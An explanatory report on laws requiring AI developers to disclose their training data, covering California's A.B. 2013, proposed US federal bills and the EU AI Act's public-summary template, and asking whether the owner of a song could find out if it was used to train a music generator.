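California's training-data law, A.B. 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post documentation on their websites covering 12 topics, including the sources or owners of their datasets, the approximate number of data points and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* shows that, on copyright, a developer must disclose only whether the datasets include any protected material. For a music generator trained on the open internet the answer is yes, so the owner of a song cannot learn from it whether that song was used. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure,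 which groups its data into broad sources such as public material and data from partners. The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

Even this limited disclosure requirement has drawn a constitutional challenge. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argues that forcing it to describe how it builds its models violates its freedom of speech. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026, finding that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win, as reported in Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). Columbia University's Knight Institute, a free-speech organization, supports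 California on appeal. It argued in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that courts should be lenient toward laws requiring accurate information about commercial products. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. California's lawyers defend the law partly by arguing that it requires only high-level descriptions. That defence would not work for a public database with an entry for every work, so the CLEAR Act would probably be harder to defend than A.B. 2013. The TRAIN Act looks safer because its disclosures would be private and concern the requester's own works.

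### Prospects in Congress

Neither the CLEAR Act nor the TRAIN Act has become law. In April 2026, the American Institute of Physics' bill-tracking page *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting (CLEAR) Act of 2026* (2026) listed introduction as the only action on the bill. The No FAKES Act, the voice-and-likeness bill that Kooker praised in 2023, has advanced further. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in June, according to Manfredi's *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act* (2026).

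The White House has sided with developers on training without ruling out disclosure. In its legislative framework of March 2026, quoted in Giella's *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (2026), the administration says it believes that training on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws". It wants the courts to resolve the dispute and urges Congress not to do anything that would affect their decision on fair use. The CLEAR and TRAIN Acts are compatible with that request because neither addresses whether training is lawful, whereas some other bills in this Congress clearly conflict with it by making developers liable for training on copyrighted material. However, the copyright proposals that Giella reports from the framework cover voluntary licensing and protection for voices and likenesses, not training records.

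On 1 September the Justice Department went further and filed a brief supporting OpenAI against the New York Times and other publishers. The brief is only advisory and appears to be the government's first intervention in the AI training cases, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). Fischer and Flynn reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the filing surprised key agencies. In the brief, reproduced in The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), the department argues that compulsory licensing would favour the largest technology companies, because smaller ones might be unable to pay, and would disadvantage American developers against foreign rivals that ignore US copyright.

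The Copyright Office has been more sympathetic to copyright owners. It accepted that AI-generated works can harm the market for human works merely by competing in the same genre. The law review article *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* argues that this theory is unconstitutional. The theory is particularly useful to record companies because Suno and Udio sell music.

The department's argument is about the cost of licences, and a log costs very little. Even if judges accept its view of fair use, a log would still be of some use to copyright owners. The brief treats data collection, training and output as separate issues. It addresses only training on written works, so it leaves open the YouTube claims against Suno and Udio. None of the three federal bills expressly requires a developer to report where it got each file.

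Pending bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the current one ends on 3 January 2027. Unless the CLEAR and TRAIN Acts pass in the next four weeks, their sponsors will have to introduce them again and start over in committee. This would be the third attempt for the TRAIN Act, which Welch first introduced in 2024.

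## Does the EU AI Act provide such records?

Copyright owners in the European Union have an extra reason to want information about training data. The EU's 2019 copyright directive has a text and data mining exception that lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer. Owners can opt out by expressly reserving the right, and a developer then needs their permission. But an owner who opts out can't tell whether a developer complied without knowing what the developer copied and when.

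The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has not yet decided whether the exception covers training generative AI. The question arose in the court's first case on generative AI and copyright, which began when the publisher Like Company sued Google in Hungary, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026). Advocate General Szpunar, whose advice to the judges is not binding, delivered his opinion on 3 November. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he reasoned that training involves copying protected works, but that exempting it would neither conflict with their normal exploitation nor unreasonably prejudice their owners. He also considered the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles.

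### Sony's letters

Sony Music Group publicly opted out on 16 May 2024, six months after Kooker's statement, and wrote to about 700 AI developers and streaming services. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sends letters to 700 AI, music streaming companies*, Sony asked each company either to undertake that it had made no unauthorized use of Sony's content or to explain what it had used. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the recipients. BBC's *Sony Music slams tech giants for unauthorised use of stars' songs* lists the details Sony wanted:

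- which of its songs the company had used to train AI systems
- how the company had accessed them
- how many copies it had made, whether they still existed and how long it had kept them
- why it had needed to keep them that long

These demands closely match the conditions of the exception, which covers only works the developer could lawfully access and lets it keep copies only as long as the analysis requires. With full answers, Sony could have checked whether a developer met both conditions for each song. Kooker had asked for accurate records without saying what they should contain, so the letters are the best available guide to what his company's parent wanted to know.

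Sony set a deadline but could not compel a reply, and a small label could hardly write to 700 companies. Opting out is awkward even for large owners. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of free copyright licences, complains in its submission *Key Issues* (2026) that there is still no agreed standard for opt-outs, and proposes an EU registry. A registry would be particularly useful for music, because a fan who uploads a song to a video site doesn't attach the record company's opt-out to the file.

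### The three duties in Article 53

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, does give developers duties to document and disclose training data. They apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 53 contains three that matter here:

- **Technical documentation.** The developer must write documentation about the model, keep it up to date, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Copyright owners have no right to see it.
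- **A copyright policy.** The developer must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs.
- **A public summary.** The developer must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

The technical documentation requirement is the closest the Act comes to a record-keeping duty. The documentation must describe the type and provenance of the training data, but a developer can do that without listing any individual works.

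Under Recital 107, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, the public summary is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. It should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and take account of trade secrets. For example, developers might list their main datasets and describe other sources in a narrative. These aims are hard to reconcile, because an owner enforces copyright in a particular work and a list of main datasets will seldom identify one.

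### What the template requires

The Commission settled the matter in favour of brevity. Its template, published in July 2025 with the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), asks for the following:

| Part of the form | What the developer must disclose | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| General information | The model, the types of data and content, and the size of each type within broad bands | Exact amounts and the mix of sources |
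| Public datasets | The name of each "large" dataset and a link to it | Names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences, and for which types of data | Who granted them and for what |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones, if publicly known | Names of the rest |
| Scraped data | Its crawlers and how they behave, the collection period, the kinds of site and the largest web domains | Other domains, page addresses and individual works |
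| User data and AI-generated data | The services or models that produced them | Individual items |
| Other sources | A narrative description | Individual items |
| Data processing | Measures to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content | Details of its internal practices |

The size bands are very wide. For audio, a developer chooses among less than 10,000 hours, 10,000 to 1 million hours, and more than 1 million hours. At three minutes per song, the middle band covers 200,000 to 20 million songs.

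A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of any one type used in training. If a developer took its audio from 50 public collections of equal size, each would make up 2%, so the developer could describe them in general terms without naming any.

For scraped data, the developer must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large company that scraped 200,000 domains would name 20,000, and a start-up that did the same would name 1,000. The list needs only the domain, such as "example.com", so the entry "youtube.com" could cover tens of millions of recordings.

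The Commission decided against requiring details of individual works because it considered that this would go beyond the "summary" that Article 53 calls for. Developers may add them voluntarily.

### Could the owner of one song find it?

Kooker's request left four points open, and the AI Act deals best with what a developer must cover. The summary covers all training content, whether or not it is under copyright, so a developer doesn't have to match files to works or check registrations, as the CLEAR Act would require. The summary is public, but it isn't detailed enough for a copyright owner looking for a particular work, and the AI Act gives the owner no right to ask for more detail.

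What a musician could learn depends on where the developer found the song. If it came from a large public dataset, the musician could follow the link and search the files. If it came from the musician's own website, the domain would probably be too small to be listed. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer owners who ask whether their content was taken from an unlisted domain.

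A musician whose song is on YouTube might get even less help. If the developer's summary lists YouTube, the recommendation doesn't apply, because it covers only domains missing from the summary. The musician would know that the developer had copied something from YouTube, one of the largest collections of music in the world, but not whether it had copied the song.

According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects summaries to help owners assess whether developers met the conditions for lawful mining. They could help somewhat. Sony could compare the collection period with the date of its opt-out, and a listed domain would give any owner a stronger basis for a lawsuit than guesses from a model's output. But these are only grounds for suspicion, and the owner would still need a court or a cooperative developer to confirm that a particular song was in the data.

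Like the notices in Schiff's bills, the summary does little to preserve evidence, because Article 53 does not require a log of individual files. For models released before 2 August 2025, the Commission lets developers leave gaps where information is unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, as long as they explain why. This exception is sensible because those models were trained before the duty applied, but it also allows the loss of information that Kooker warned about.

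### Which music generators does it cover?

Suno and Udio probably don't have to publish a summary, so its lack of detail may not matter in their case. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative test, under which a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. A model that meets this test still doesn't count as general-purpose if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks.

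One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10²⁴ operations specifically to generate music from text prompts that include lyrics. The Commission does not regard it as a general-purpose model if making music is all it does well, even though it exceeds the computing threshold tenfold and the Commission counts sung lyrics as speech. The products that made Suno and Udio known fit this description. A broader model that writes, answers questions and also generates songs would be covered.

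The exemption follows from the purpose of these rules, which is largely to help companies that build products on general-purpose models understand those models. It makes much less sense for copyright, since a dedicated music generator competes with recordings more directly than a chatbot does. The copyright directive still applies to music models, at least when developers copy works in the EU, so owners can opt out of training, but they don't get the summary meant to help them check. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

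### Publication and enforcement

Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to publish the summary for models released on or after that date. They have until 2 August 2027 to do so for older models. Developers who train a model further on new data generally have to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although many large developers had released updated models since the template came out.

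The researchers scored each document on up to 242 points, such as whether the developer had named a dataset and whether the description was clear. They weighted the points by importance and converted the results into grades for transparency and usefulness. Apertus, a family of Swiss language models, did best, with an A and an A+. Microsoft's Phi-4 document got a D and an F. Microsoft answered a question about the data used by stating that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

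These grades measure how well developers completed the form, not whether an owner could find a work. Bria AI got an A for usefulness with a summary that reported training only on licensed data. Blankvoort and colleagues note that the template requires little disclosure in that case. A music company that claimed to train only on licensed recordings could submit a complete summary without naming any record company.

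Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now inspect models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Even for a start-up, the maximum is several times the CLEAR Act's annual cap of $2.5 million. However, the AI Office checks only whether a developer has filled in the template correctly. It will not investigate whether a particular song was in the training data, so a developer cannot be fined under these rules merely because its summary doesn't mention that song.

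According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Some concerned security, but the requests also covered training data. Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright, but she did not name them. Many developers had disclosed little or nothing by then.

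If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to answer. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, but these were about safety incidents. The August requests at least show that the Commission is prepared to pursue missing summaries, though even a full set of summaries would not amount to work-level records.

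### The dispute over more detail

The record industry wants much more. IFPI's *Music in the EU* (2026) calls for developers to keep records of the content they use and disclose them to people with a legitimate interest. This is close to Kooker's request, but it also specifies who should have access. IFPI asks for either a work-by-work list or a comprehensive list of sources. It also proposes adding a compulsory "second tier" to the template. The public would still get a summary, while owners seeking to enforce or license their rights could ask for more detailed records.

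The argument for confidentiality, which Udio made in New York, is that details of training data can reveal strategic choices. The Commission accepted the general point when it drafted the template, so developers don't have to disclose their exact mix of data. It also reasoned that licensed data needs little disclosure because the owners are parties to the contracts. That is true of a record company, but an artist signed to one may not know what the company has licensed.

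Confidentiality is a much weaker objection to IFPI's second tier, which, like the TRAIN Act, would give detailed records only to owners with a stake in them. The difficulty is legal, because IFPI wants the Commission to add this tier to the existing template, and the Commission has already concluded that Article 53 does not cover details of individual works. The Commission would have to abandon that reading or persuade legislators to amend the Act. Because the template applies only to general-purpose models, the second tier would also not cover a dedicated music generator unless the scope changed.

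IFPI also suggests that national governments ease the burden of proof for owners when a developer has not been transparent enough, an idea it says has been proposed in France. Such a rule would work much like the TRAIN Act's presumption of copying. It may be the more promising route for musicians, because a national legislature could apply it to any developer, including one that makes only music models.

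In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to urge new rules protecting creative works from AI training (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright*, 2026). The Parliament can't change the law by itself, because the Commission must first propose legislation. In September the Commission opened a consultation on copyright that covered AI, live-event piracy, performers' pay and scientific research, with a deadline of 3 November (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). The Commission asked about possible measures but did not commit to any.

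The record industry has reasons to be wary of wider reform. IFPI argues that nobody can credibly judge the existing rules until the EU has fully enforced them, and it opposes any legislation that would weaken copyright owners' exclusive rights. If legislators reopened copyright law to require better records, they could also make licensing compulsory.
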